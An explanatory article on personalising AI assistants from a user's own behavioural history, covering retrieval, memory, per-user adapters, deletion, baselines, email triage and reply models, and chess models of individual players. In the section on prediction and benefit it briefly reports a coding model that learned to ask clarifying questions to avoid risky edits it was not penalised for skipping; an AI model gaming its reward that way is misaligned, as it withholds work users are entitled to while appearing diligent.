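# Training personal AI assistants on a user's own behavioural history

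## What a behavioural history is and how an assistant can use it

A personal AI assistant is software that answers questions, drafts messages and carries out small tasks for one person. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The same model serves millions of people and starts with no information about any of them. Users can supply this information by describing themselves. An assistant can also draw on a behavioural history, which is a time-ordered record of what a person did, decided or wrote, rather than what they say about themselves.

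Personalisation means using information about a user to change a model's output for that user. In *Beyond Isolated Behaviors*, Wang, Mou and colleagues (2026) formally define the task as producing a response to a new query given the user's history, a chronologically ordered list of query-response pairs. They point out that many existing methods ignore the order. This loses information. For example, someone who read a newsletter every week until March and has archived it unread ever since probably no longer wants it, but a count of how often they opened it would suggest that they do.

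### Three kinds of record in one inbox

Ines, an invented user, runs a small design firm. Her mail program logs what she does with each message: she opened a client's message at 8:12, archived a newsletter unread, and left a letter from the tax office for nine days. Such actions are plentiful and are recorded without any effort on her part. *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior* (2019) describes a study of Yahoo Mail logs in which the most frequent actions were reading, replying, deleting, and deleting without reading. Actions are also ambiguous. Ines archives an invoice because she has paid it and a sales pitch because she doesn't care about it, but both produce the same log entry.

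Her judgements are explicit decisions about particular items, such as flagging one message as important or answering "no" when the assistant asks whether another can wait. Judgements are easier to interpret than actions, but much rarer. They differ from a general self-description such as "clients always come first", which may not match her log.

Most of her writing is replies. A single reply can show her tone, her prices and how she turns down work, and it usually also quotes the person she is answering. Almost everything an assistant could learn from an inbox involves correspondents, the other people whose messages and details appear in a user's records.

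### Putting the record in front of the model

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine its output. The context is the text and images a model receives when it answers, which don't change the weights. The most direct way to use Ines's history is to place all of it in the context, ahead of her request for a draft reply to a supplier, so that the model works from her actual messages. The drawback is that a longer history slows down the answers. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) explains that the model's attention mechanism compares each piece of the text with the others, so the computation grows with the square of the length. Doubling the length of the history roughly quadruples this computation.

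Retrieval avoids most of that by searching a user's records for passages that seem relevant and putting only those in the context. For the supplier's message, it might fetch four earlier exchanges with the same firm. The result can be no better than the search, a limit that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. If a note from Ines to her business partner explains her real objection to the supplier but never names the firm, a search that matches words will miss it.

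Memory is the set of notes an assistant stores about a user and reuses in later conversations, for example "Ines changed accountants in June; the new one is Lindqvist". A note takes little computation to include every time, but whoever or whatever wrote it has already decided which details to drop. According to *User as Engram* (Li, 2026), shipped assistants rely mostly on memory and retrieval.

### Training on the record

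Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. For Ines, one example might be an incoming message together with the reply she sent. The training program measures the probability the model assigned to her reply, adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that reply more probable, and moves on to the next example. The same procedure works for actions, with "archive" or "keep" in place of the reply.

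Few systems would store a complete model for every user. They usually use an adapter, a small set of added weights that adjusts a shared model for one user or task. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives its formula as W′ = W + γBA. W is a table of original weights, which stay fixed, B and A are two much thinner tables that training fills in, and γ is a scaling constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. A server can therefore keep one copy of the shared model and many users' adapters. Thinking Machines found that LoRA performed as well as training all the weights when the set of examples was small or medium-sized.

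Such training can now run on a phone. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) splits it into two stages. A server first trains a task adapter on many people's records to teach the model the task, and the phone then trains a per-user adapter on its owner's records alone. On an iPhone 17 Pro, training on a history of 405 product reviews took about an hour and three quarters and half a battery charge. Shorter histories, with a median of 36 records, took a median of three minutes. Training and retrieval also complemented each other. When the model had to pick which of two papers an author had cited, it was right 53.6% of the time with the task adapter alone, barely better than chance, and 71.6% of the time with retrieval added.

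Weights are a poor place to store some information, though. Li found that per-user adapters could repeat a stored fact, such as the name of a user's cardiologist, but did poorly on questions that required reasoning from it. An adapter also affects every output, including those unrelated to the stored facts. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, adding adapters that held individual users' facts more than tripled the average prediction error on unrelated text. But stronger models that had already been trained to follow instructions showed little visible harm to their reasoning. For Ines, this suggests keeping the accountant's name in a note and using training for habits and style, which are harder to write down.

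Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, called rewards, instead of worked examples. The model tries something, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simple version for the code editor Cursor, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. An assistant could apply the same scheme to an "Archive this?" button in Ines's inbox. If she accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the button is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing it only when p exceeds 25%. If Ines wanted far fewer interruptions, rewards of 0.1 for accepting and −0.9 for rejecting would raise the threshold to 90%.

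When there is no click to use as a reward, a reward model can provide one by scoring the answer. It learns to score from people's choices between pairs of answers. Both kinds of reward carry little information. Thinking Machines estimates that a model learns roughly one bit of information per attempt from this kind of training, while training on written examples can use every word. Sixty yes-or-no clicks a day from one person hold at most sixty bits, which is one reason companies tend to pool clicks from many users.

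Pooling means training one shared model for everyone. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor's engineers collect billions of tokens (word pieces) from users' interactions with a coding model, convert them into rewards, adjust all the model's weights and release a new version as often as every five hours. A shared model can improve quickly for the average user, but pooling does not personalise it by itself. Ines receives the same weights as everybody else, and her dislike of Friday meetings has little effect on them.

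### Storage, updating and deletion

If Ines changes accountants, or later wants every trace of the old one gone, the choice of method matters a good deal.

| Method | What the system keeps | When a new fact takes effect | What deletion requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | The original records | At the next request | Deleting the record |
| Retrieval | The original records and a search index | Once the index includes it | Deleting the record and its index entry |
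| Memory | Short notes, separate from the records | Usually in the next conversation | Deleting the note as well as its source |
| Adapter for one user | A small file of weights, and perhaps the training examples | After another training run, minutes to hours later | Deleting the file and examples, or retraining to remove a single item |
| Shared model | Changes spread across weights that everyone uses | After the next release | Retraining without the data, or an approximation to that |

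Deleting a conversation may not delete the notes an assistant saved from it. Ines could delete the whole thread about her old accountant and still find the name in a later draft. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and adds that the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* similarly says that a new fact is available in the next conversation, and that the stored entry remains after the conversation it came from until the user removes it.

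A personal adapter looks easier to delete. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) proposes keeping each user's influence out of the shared weights and in files of 2 to 5 megabytes, so that deleting the files removes that influence. Whether this works depends on how the adapters were trained. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), each user who corrected a robot's behaviour had an adapter, but it was trained while the other users' adapters were active. The adapters came to depend on one another, and deleting one cut the success rate on one task to 2%.

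A shared model has no separate file for each person to delete. The reference method for removing someone's data is to retrain the model without it, which *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls computationally prohibitive for modern language models. Approximations that take less computation, known as machine unlearning, are unreliable. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which "forgotten" information came back when the questioner rephrased or translated the question.

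### Telling personalisation from a good guess

Suppose that Ines archives 85 of every 100 messages. A program that always predicts "archive" is then 85% accurate without reading any of them. A model with 87% accuracy gets only two more messages in every 100 right. On a test of 200 messages, that is a difference of four, which could easily be due to chance. Accuracy also hides the errors that matter to Ines, because the always-archive program misses all 15 messages that she wanted to keep.

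A model has to beat the population baseline, which is the accuracy reached by predicting what people in general do, without data on the individual. If most people archive most of their mail, the baseline prediction for Ines is always "archive". That prediction is right for the 85% of her mail that she archives, so a model with 87% accuracy has learned little about her. If most people kept their mail, her 85% archiving rate would itself be information about her, but a single number would capture it.

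A personalised recommender can perform worse than one that ignores individual users. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a system that works from written profiles of its users. For each of 200 people, the system had to rank one item the person had chosen against 99 they had never interacted with. It scored 0.542, while ranking items by popularity scored 0.697. A standard method that learns from users' choices scored 0.806 on the same data, so the data contained useful information about individual preferences that the profile-based system failed to capture.

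A history can help for reasons unrelated to its owner, so beating the baseline doesn't show that the model has adapted to the user. Four of Ines's replies in the context show the model what a business email looks like, and anyone's replies might have done that. Researchers therefore compare the results with those from another user's history. Geyko and colleagues did this for a task in which the model predicts the tag a user gave a film. An adapter trained on the user's own history raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, while one trained on another user's history raised it by 1.2. Those figures count every prediction equally, so people with long histories dominate them. When each person counted equally, the gains were 3.0 points with the user's own history and 1.0 with another user's.

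If the swap replaces Ines's history with a plumber's, the model may do worse only because plumbers receive different mail. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sorting news articles into categories. A user's own history added 2.3 points over a model trained without any history, but category labels alone reproduced 86% of the gap between a user's own history and a random stranger's. For people not included in training, their own history beat a similar user's by 0.65 points, too little to establish that the advantage was real. A fairer swap for Ines would use the history of another owner of a small design firm. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses this kind of matching to choose which records to show a model. It replaces a user's records one at a time with matched records from other people and measures what the originals add.

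### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

People sometimes give a different answer when asked the same question again. Their test-retest consistency, which is how often they give the same answer, limits how well anyone can predict them. Recommender-system researchers call this limit the "magic barrier". Users give the same item different ratings on different days, and *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) treats improvements beyond that level of noise as meaningless.

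In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave 1,052 American adults the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart. Always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A language model with each person's interview and other survey answers in its context was right 72.8% of the time, about two thirds of the way from the baseline to the retest figure. The study used self-reports rather than behavioural records, but the same calculation can be used for predictions made from behavioural records.

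Many papers instead divide a model's accuracy by the retest figure, which makes the result look better. By that measure the model scores 92%, but always giving the most common answer, which ignores the individual, scores 75%. The same problem affects results for digital twins, which are language models given extensive data on a real person in order to answer as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a set of twins with 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the human retest benchmark. We can't tell from either number how much the twins captured about the individual without knowing what the most common answer would score.

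Ines's agreement with herself is only a rough ceiling on how well a model can match her. Suppose she has a settled view of every message but marks the opposite one time in ten, at random. Two of her sortings would agree on 82% of messages (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that knew her settled view would match either sorting 90% of the time. Correlations behave similarly. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies the classical rule that even a perfect predictor's correlation with a noisy measure cannot exceed the square root of that measure's reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 permits a correlation of 0.8. Actions pose a further difficulty because the situation in which Ines handled an email cannot be repeated to see whether she would do the same again.

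### Prediction, benefit and control

Anyone evaluating a system of this kind should ask separately whether the model can predict the person, whether the person benefits, and who controls the record and the model. Baselines and retests help answer only the first question. A model might correctly predict that Ines will ignore the tax office's letter for nine days, but an assistant that hid the letter because of that prediction would serve her badly.

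Rewards drawn from behaviour can go wrong in a similar way. Cursor's engineers found that their coding model had started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Even accurate personal information can do harm through over-personalisation, which means using it where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or makes the answer worse. For example, Ines might ask for a good pasta recipe and get one that mentions her overdue invoices. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, traces this problem to systems that retrieve irrelevant notes and then give them too much weight.

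Who controls the record and the model weights depends on where they are stored. An adapter trained on Ines's phone can stay there, but a mail provider, an employer or an AI company may hold the messages and any model built from them. Her consent, if she gave it, covers only her own part of the inbox, and the supplier, the accountant and the clients wrote much of the rest.

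## Learning one person's email triage and replies

An email assistant can learn from a user's history how to triage incoming messages, which means sorting them by how much attention they need, and how to write replies. Triage came first. In 2010, long before language models could write a passable reply, Google was training a separate triage model for each of millions of Gmail users.

### Gmail's Priority Inbox

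Google's Priority Inbox, launched in 2010, ranks a user's mail by how likely the user is to act on it. In *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater say this is harder than filtering spam because users disagree about what is important. Google had plenty of data for training one model for everybody but very little about any single person, so it combined a shared model with one for each user.

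The labels came from users' behaviour, so that the feature would work without asking them anything. A message counted as important if the recipient opened it, replied to it or marked it as important within a set number of days after delivery. Messages that the recipient had no chance to see didn't count either way. If the limit was a week, the model would have learned nothing from the tax office letter that Ines left for nine days.

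The system describes each message with several hundred features. These are numbers that record, for example, what share of the sender's mail the recipient reads, whether the recipient started the thread, and whether the subject contains a word that the recipient has recently responded to. It then computes a score s and turns the score into a probability p:

s = Σ fᵢgᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

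Here fᵢ is the value of feature i, gᵢ is a shared weight learned from everyone's mail, and wᵢ is the user's own weight. The second sum also includes extra features that exist only for that user. Because the two sums are added, the personal weights only have to record how the user differs from other people.

Once the user has acted, or has failed to, the system calculates an error e. This is 1 − p if the message turned out to be important and −p if it didn't. Each personal weight then changes by

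fᵢ × sgn(e) × max(|e| − ε, 0) / (‖f‖² + 1/(2C))

The term sgn(e) is +1 or −1, depending on the direction of the error. Errors smaller than the tolerance ε change nothing. ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared feature values. A larger C makes the step larger.

Suppose a supplier sends Ines an invoice, and three features have the value 1: she has written to the sender before, the subject contains "invoice", and she did not start the thread. The shared weights are 0.8, −0.5 and −0.7, and her own weights are still zero. The score is −0.4, which gives a 40% probability that she will reply. Ines replies, so the error is 0.60. With ε = 0.1 and C = 0.5, each of her three weights rises by 0.50 / (3 + 1), or about 0.125. The same message would now score −0.03, a probability of 49%.

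All three weights rose equally, although perhaps only the sender mattered to Ines. If she ignores invoices from strangers, later updates will bring the weight for "invoice" back down. The engineers gave C a higher value when they trusted the label more. If Ines had marked the message as important herself and C had been 5, the probability would have risen to 52%.

Priority Inbox marked a message as important when its score passed a threshold that differed from user to user. Aberdeen and colleagues found that people varied greatly in how much mail they wanted marked, and that this preference could not be inferred from their actions. Many people open a lot of mail that is interesting but not important. The system therefore relied on manual corrections. If a user repeatedly marked messages as important, or repeatedly marked them as unimportant, it adjusted that user's threshold immediately.

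Accuracy was about 80%, plus or minus 5 points, measured against the labels taken from behaviour. That figure is hard to interpret because the engineers do not report how accurate a program would have been if it had called every message unimportant. Some of the counted errors may also have been correct rankings, since a user who opened a message out of curiosity might well have agreed with the system that it was unimportant.

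A second test is more informative because it compared the shared model with the personal ones on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand. The shared model alone was wrong on 45% of them. Adding personal weights cut the error to 38%, and then adding personal thresholds cut it to 31%. A threshold is only a single number per user, but it helped as much as all the personal weights did. These error rates don't describe ordinary mail, since people mostly mark messages the system has got wrong.

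Google also found that the roughly 2,000 employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail overall, and 13% less time reading unimportant mail, than other employees who received similar volumes of mail. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported that typical users among the public spent 15% less time reading email than Gmail users without the feature. Neither source describes random assignment, so people who chose the feature may already have been faster readers. The figures also don't measure whether anyone missed a message that mattered.

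### Triage from a few hundred labels

By 2026, a software developer had built a triage model for his own inbox. He labelled a few hundred emails as "priority", "FYI" or "ignore", trained the model on three quarters of them and kept the remaining 90 for testing. Labelling the emails explicitly avoided Priority Inbox's problem of having to infer what opening a message meant.

For each email, he computed an embedding, which is a list of a few thousand numbers that a language model produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. He added a few facts, such as whether he was in the "To" or the "Cc" line and whether he had ever written to the sender. He then trained a logistic regression, the kind of model Google had used, to predict his label from the embedding and these facts. It was right on 74 of the 90 test emails, or 82%. He had labelled 42 of the 90 "ignore", so always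 predicting "ignore" would have scored 47%.

He also gave the language model GPT-5.2 a written description of his criteria and asked it to sort the same messages. It scored 68%, doing very well on the kinds of mail his description covered, such as newsletters, and poorly on borderline cases. In this small, direct comparison, his decisions were a better guide to how he sorts mail than his own description was.

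The developer gave GPT-5.2 none of the labelled examples, so the comparison doesn't show that a small classifier is better at triage than a language model. When he fine-tuned a smaller language model, GPT-4.1 mini, on roughly the same labels, it also scored 82%. He did not try putting the examples in GPT-5.2's context, or retrieving the few most similar ones for each new message.

The classifier could also skip a message if no label had both a probability of at least 50% and a lead of at least 20 points over the next. With this rule, it labelled 69 of the 90 messages and got 64 of those right (93%). The table gives the results by category. Precision is the share of messages given a label that belonged in that category. Recall is the share of messages belonging in a category that were given its label, so skipped messages lower recall.

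| His label | Test emails | Precision | Recall | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 11 | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| FYI | 37 | 90% | 76% | 19% |
| Ignore | 42 | 94% | 74% | 21% |

The classifier did worst on priority messages, the category that mattered most. Of the 11, it found five, skipped five and filed one under "FYI". That one was a payment receipt for a passport renewal. Receipts usually went under "FYI", but he needed to print this one for his application, which the classifier could not have learned from older receipts.

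Skipping a message is a fairly safe way to fail, since its owner still sees it and can sort it himself. The fine-tuned language model skipped nothing, but it found only six of the 11 priority messages and filed the other five under "FYI", where he might not have looked for them in time. Both systems were 82% accurate, but someone worried about missing a deadline would have good reason to prefer the one that skips.

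One inbox can show that the method is possible, and this one also indicates how much effort it takes. Predictions were poor until the training set held more than 250 emails. Priority messages made up less than a tenth of his recent mail, so he had to search his archive for older ones. Few users would do that much labelling before seeing any benefit.

The test can't show how well the method would work for Ines, and it was too small to give precise results even for the developer. With 90 messages, an observed accuracy of 82% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 73% to 89%. For recall on priority mail, with only 11 messages, the range is about 21% to 72%. The developer didn't label the messages a second time, so his consistency is unknown, and he had no one else's labels to use in place of his. His labels will also go out of date, since a recruiter's message may be a priority while someone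 is looking for work and a distraction a month later.

The classifier ran in his browser, but he had to send the text of his mail to OpenAI to compute the embeddings. He also tried embedding models that ran on his own computer. The best of these was right on 97% of the messages it sorted, but it sorted only 64% of all messages, compared with 77% for OpenAI's model.

### Panza: learning to write from sent mail

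A triage model only chooses among a few labels, while a model that writes replies has to produce the whole text. Training the reply model requires a request to pair with each email, but Ines's sent-mail folder contains only the emails, not the requests she would have typed to get an assistant to write them. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) supplied the missing requests by having a language model infer one from each email. A peer-reviewed version, *Panza* (2026), followed in March.

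Their system first gives a language model one of the user's sent emails and asks it to summarise the email in one to three sentences, as an instruction to write it. The researchers call these summaries reverse instructions. For example, one volunteer, David, had told Cheryl that her proposal looked good and that they might discuss it further the next day. The model turned this into an instruction to write to Cheryl, approve the proposal and suggest discussing it in more detail the next day.

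Next, the system trains an adapter on the pairs, with the instruction as the input and the real email as the correct output. The instruction already contains the email's content, so the adapter mostly learns how this person would word it. RoSA, a variant of LoRA that also adjusts a sparse set of individual weights, gave the best results. Training usually took less than an hour on a single graphics card. The finished model ran on a laptop and took about six seconds to write an average email.

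When the user asks for a new email, the system also retrieves similar old ones, places them in the context and asks the model to use any relevant facts. In Ines's case, those facts might include a delivery address or the name of the supplier's account manager, details that often came from correspondents who never agreed to this use. At first, retrieval sometimes made the content less accurate, apparently because the model copied too much from old emails. The researchers therefore included retrieved emails in training too, some of them irrelevant, so that the model could learn when to ignore them.

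The drafts were scored with two automatic measures, BLEU and MAUVE. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a draft shares with the email the person sent. MAUVE measures how similar the model's emails, as a group, are to the person's real emails, on a scale from 0 to 1. For David, an untrained Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 0.11 on BLEU and 0.02 on MAUVE, even with retrieval. The fully trained version scored 0.35 on BLEU and 1.0 on MAUVE.

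A larger model did not make up for the lack of training. The researchers put two users' email histories in the context of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Its MAUVE scores were 0.009 and 0.004, against 0.96 and 0.93 for the trained adapters, while its BLEU scores were only somewhat lower. It conveyed much of the content but did not sound like the users. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found a milder version of the same problem in later models. Given a few writing samples from more than 400 ordinary authors, leading models partly imitated their emails and news articles but struggled with their blogs and forum posts.

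The researchers also ran a version of the swap test, in which each user's model wrote the other users' emails. Each model scored between 0.6 and 1.0 on MAUVE for its own user and close to 0 for everyone else, so the adapters had learned something specific to each person. For any given user, all the models scored about the same on BLEU. Swapping the history changed the style of the emails but left their content much the same.

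Training on 25 emails produced about 90% of the full set's BLEU score and about 85% of its MAUVE score. With 75 to 100 emails, which Ines probably sends in a couple of weeks, BLEU essentially matched the full set's score, but MAUVE needed more emails to do so.

#### How people judged the emails

Six volunteers trained models on their own mail and rated 32 drafts from each system on a scale from 1 (needs a complete rewrite) to 3 (would send with minor changes at most). Llama 3 with retrieval averaged 2.10, and the version with a RoSA adapter averaged 2.65. On the 16 prompts that everyone shared, however, one volunteer rated Llama 3 higher than the adapter, with averages of 2.94 and 2.50. All six had technical degrees, which they needed to train the models without showing the researchers their mail.

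In another test, participants tried to work out which of four models had written each email. Two of the models imitated people the participants knew, one imitated a stranger from the Enron corpus, a public collection of employees' emails from the collapsed energy company, and one was Llama 3 without an adapter. Participants identified the two acquaintances' models about 64% of the time. Nicolicioiu and colleagues' comparison with 25% for random guessing makes the task look harder than it was, because participants could usually rule out the stranger and the plain Llama 3, and a guess between the two acquaintances would then be right half the time. In one of the three trials, the scores for the acquaintances' models were 54% and 45%, no better than such a guess.

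In the last test, acquaintances judged whether individual emails seemed genuine. They suspected a machine in 6 of 25 real emails, 7 of 25 from a model trained on most of the author's mail, 8 of 25 from one trained on only 75 emails, and 16 of 25 from Llama 3. Results varied widely between authors, with one author's acquaintance suspecting all five emails from the model trained on more mail and two others suspecting none. The 75-email result also means that a stranger with that many of someone's emails could train a model to impersonate them convincingly.

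A Panza adapter fits only the model it was trained with. *Recompile, Don't Transport* (2026) tried to move 12 Enron employees' adapters to a larger model of the same family. This failed every time because the two models' tables of weights had different shapes. Training a new adapter took between 47 seconds and about three minutes on a data-centre graphics card, and 250 of the user's emails were enough to recover the personalisation. So if Ines wants to move her style to next year's model, whoever trains the new adapter will need her sent mail again.

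### Replying without being told what to say

A Panza user tells the system what the email should say. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (Hong and Li, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the system, TRACE, must predict a reply from only the incoming message and earlier correspondence. TRACE also has to account for how a person's writing varies between contacts and changes over the course of a relationship. For example, Ines might write full paragraphs to a new client in January but reply "Yes, fine" by June.

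TRACE changes the language model's context but not its weights. It lists the words the author uses most and those they use more with this contact than with others. It also measures 20 style features of past replies, such as length, greetings and question marks, and extends recent trends to forecast these features in the next reply. The model, GPT-5.6-terra, writes a draft, and a small program trained by reinforcement learning then chooses whether to keep it, edit it lightly or start again. When the real reply arrives, the program receives a reward if the revision brought the draft's style closer to that of the real reply.

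Hong and Li tested the system on 216 emails from eight Enron employees, in chronological order so that it never saw later emails. Their main measure was the average squared difference between the draft and the real reply across the 20 features. Without any history, the error was 0.096. Ordinary retrieval of up to three earlier exchanges gave most of the improvement, reducing the error to 0.051, and the standard version of TRACE reduced it to 0.043.

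More accurate style forecasts did not improve TRACE's drafts. When TRACE used the last five replies to a contact instead of the last three, its forecast of the author's style became 1.6% more accurate, but the style error of the drafts rose by 4.9%. Replacing the trends with plain historical averages improved the forecast by 4.1% and left the drafts practically unchanged.

Part of the reason may be that an email, unlike a forecast, can't be an average. Suppose Ines opens half her replies with a greeting, at random. A forecast of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, but drafts that include a greeting at random half the time have an average squared error of 0.5. An assistant that reproduced her habit perfectly would therefore do worse than the forecast on this measure. The language model may also fail to follow the forecast, and Hong and Li present turning such estimates into useful guidance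 as the unsolved part of the problem.

They also swapped the list of words typical of one contact for that of another contact of the same user, and the style error rose by only 0.9%. None of the five components they removed or altered made a statistically reliable difference, which is unsurprising with eight users. They did not ask the users, or anyone else, to judge the drafts. The study supports showing the model past exchanges with the same person, but gives little reason yet to add the more elaborate components.

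### Why stock assistants sound alike

Without a user's emails to work from, a model writes in its own tone. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 600 emails from people and language models playing a human-resources officer in a game. For example, the player had to refuse a new employee a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. Another language model rated each email for formality and for empathy, meaning how far the writer tried to understand and help the recipient. The researchers checked these ratings against people's.

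The models' emails were mostly both formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied much more. When a model rewrote a person's email, the result moved towards the models' usual tone, and the emails furthest from that tone changed the most. An assistant that offers to improve a draft may therefore remove what was personal about it.

Asking for a different tone did not always work. The researchers told one fairly small model, Qwen 3 30B, to rewrite emails so that they would score 1 out of 7 for both formality and empathy. It failed until they included examples of blunt emails that people had written. Even with the examples, it predicted people's blunt emails less well than its own. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step, was about 2.4 for its own emails. For people's blunt emails, it was 39 without examples and 11 with them.

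The game probably exaggerates the contrast. It dealt with delicate personnel matters, where warmth and formality are reasonable, and some players became curt because repeated failure annoyed them. It also shows why the models' tone might spread. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, passed 23.5% of people's attempts, compared with 48% and 54% of attempts by the two best models. If software increasingly reads and ranks workplace email, people may have a reason to write in the style it rates highly.

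In the essay *AI Horseless Carriages* (2025), Koomen described asking Gmail's drafting feature to tell his boss that his daughter had the flu and he wouldn't be in. The draft was wordy and formal, whereas he would have written a single line. He argued that the model could have written that line, but Google's instructions prevented it.

Most AI products combine the user's request with a system prompt before the model answers. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the developer usually writes and the user usually can't see or change. Koomen guessed that Google's system prompt asked for a businesslike tone suitable for anybody. In a demonstration, he replaced it with his own, in which he explained that he was busy, preferred one-line emails and often left out punctuation. The model, GPT-4o mini, then wrote a short note that he called perfect. He concluded that people should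 be able to edit the system prompt of any assistant that acts on their behalf. Google's examples still lean towards formality, and *Draft emails with Gemini in Gmail* suggests using the feature to turn a rough outline into a formal email.

Both explanations can be true, since a developer's instructions can reinforce a tone that the model already tends towards, but they suggest different remedies. Koomen's demonstration shows that a short self-description can fix an obvious mismatch, at least when the user knows his own style and it is easy to describe. Qwen's failure with blunt emails and GPT-5.2's trouble with the developer's borderline messages suggest that examples can still help where descriptions are not enough. Koomen wanted Gmail to draft his prompt from his old emails and let him edit it. He could then read and correct the description of his style, which he couldn't do with an adapter.

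### Sounding like the user and deciding like the user

Suppose the supplier asks Ines for another two weeks to deliver. She might agree, refuse, or ask for a discount in return. An assistant could write all three replies in her style, with her usual greeting and brevity, and a measure of style would rate them equally, even though only one matches what she would have decided.

The Panza results provide little evidence about that decision because it had already been made in the instruction. The evaluators who judged whether emails seemed genuine didn't see the instructions, so they couldn't tell whether a convincing email had the right content. One sample email was brisk and natural but got the content wrong. The instruction was to mention being in the office on Thursday afternoon and Friday, but the model trained on the Enron employee Sara's mail wrote that she would be out of the office on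 Friday.

Comparing BLEU scores from two studies gives a rough idea of how much the instruction contributes. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that, for four Enron employees, Llama 3 with retrieval and an instruction but no personal training scored between 12 and 15 out of 100. In Hong and Li's test, a much newer model with retrieval scored 1.8 when given the incoming message but no instruction. The studies used different emails and calculated BLEU differently, and a good reply need not resemble the one the person sent. But the gap is large enough to suggest that working out what someone will say is much harder than phrasing it.

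Ines's decision about the delivery may depend on a phone call, her bank balance or how the supplier treated her last year, and her mailbox may contain none of these. *Longitudinal Persona Modeling*, an undated account by the blogger sumukshashidhar of fine-tuning a model on about five years of his own messages and other writing, describes similar gaps. The model struggled with beliefs that had changed over the years, assumptions he rarely wrote down, and which version of himself a given reader should get. He could also immediately spot tiny errors that an acquaintance judging five emails might miss.

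A fair test of decisions would hide the instruction from the model and have it predict whether the user accepted, refused or postponed. It would then compare the model's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer, and with that of a model given another person's history. Triage tests come closer to this than reply tests do, because labelling an email "priority" or "ignore" is a small decision. The passport receipt shows that even a triage decision can depend on information that isn't in the inbox.

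Suggesting a reply too early can also interfere with the user's decision. In Vox's *Hey Google, stop trying to write my emails!* (2026), a columnist describes opening an email from her literary agent and seeing Gmail's suggested reply before she had read any of the message. An assistant could instead show Ines the supplier's request, ask whether she agrees to the delay, and write the reply after she answers.

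How much time that saves depends on the email. Koomen pointed out that his instruction about the flu was longer than the message he would have sent, so even with a perfect imitation of his style, it would have been quicker to write the email himself. He expected more from an assistant that read his mail, sorted it and prepared drafts for review. Ines would benefit most on replies that need only a one-word decision from her but run to three paragraphs about delivery dates, deposits and addresses, most of which she has written before.

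## Training a chess model on one player's moves

Chess records contain much more of what matters to a decision than a mailbox does. Ines's answer to her supplier may depend on a phone call that left no trace in her mailbox, but a chessboard shows the whole position, the rules determine which moves are legal, and online chess sites record every move. Hanna points out in *Amadeus* (2026) that a chess game, unlike a conversation, leaves little doubt about what each side did. Lichess, a free site that publishes its games, hosts almost 100 million of them a month, and some members have played tens of thousands each. Researchers can therefore train a model on thousands of one person's games and test it on that person's other games.

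### From typical players to one player

Chess programs overtook the best human players around 2005, but a program that looks for the best move predicts an ordinary player's moves poorly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, which has a similar design to DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero but learns to predict the move a person made. Maia has nine versions, for players rated from 1100 to 1900. A rating measures skill from past results, and on Lichess a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. Because each version predicts what people of about the same skill would do, Maia is a demanding population baseline.

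In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) then fine-tuned a separate copy of Maia for each of 400 Lichess players who had each played at least 20,000 games. They trained each copy on 80% of the player's games, which took about 40 minutes on one graphics card, and tested it on held-back games. They measured move-matching accuracy, or how often the model's first choice was the move the player made. They left out each side's first five moves because people tend to repeat the same openings.

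The personal models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the version of Maia closest to each player's rating. To find out how much data this required, the researchers also trained models for samples of 40 people who had played less. The final version of their paper, from 2022, gives these results:

| Games the player had played (at least) | Closest Maia | Personal model | Difference in points |
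|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
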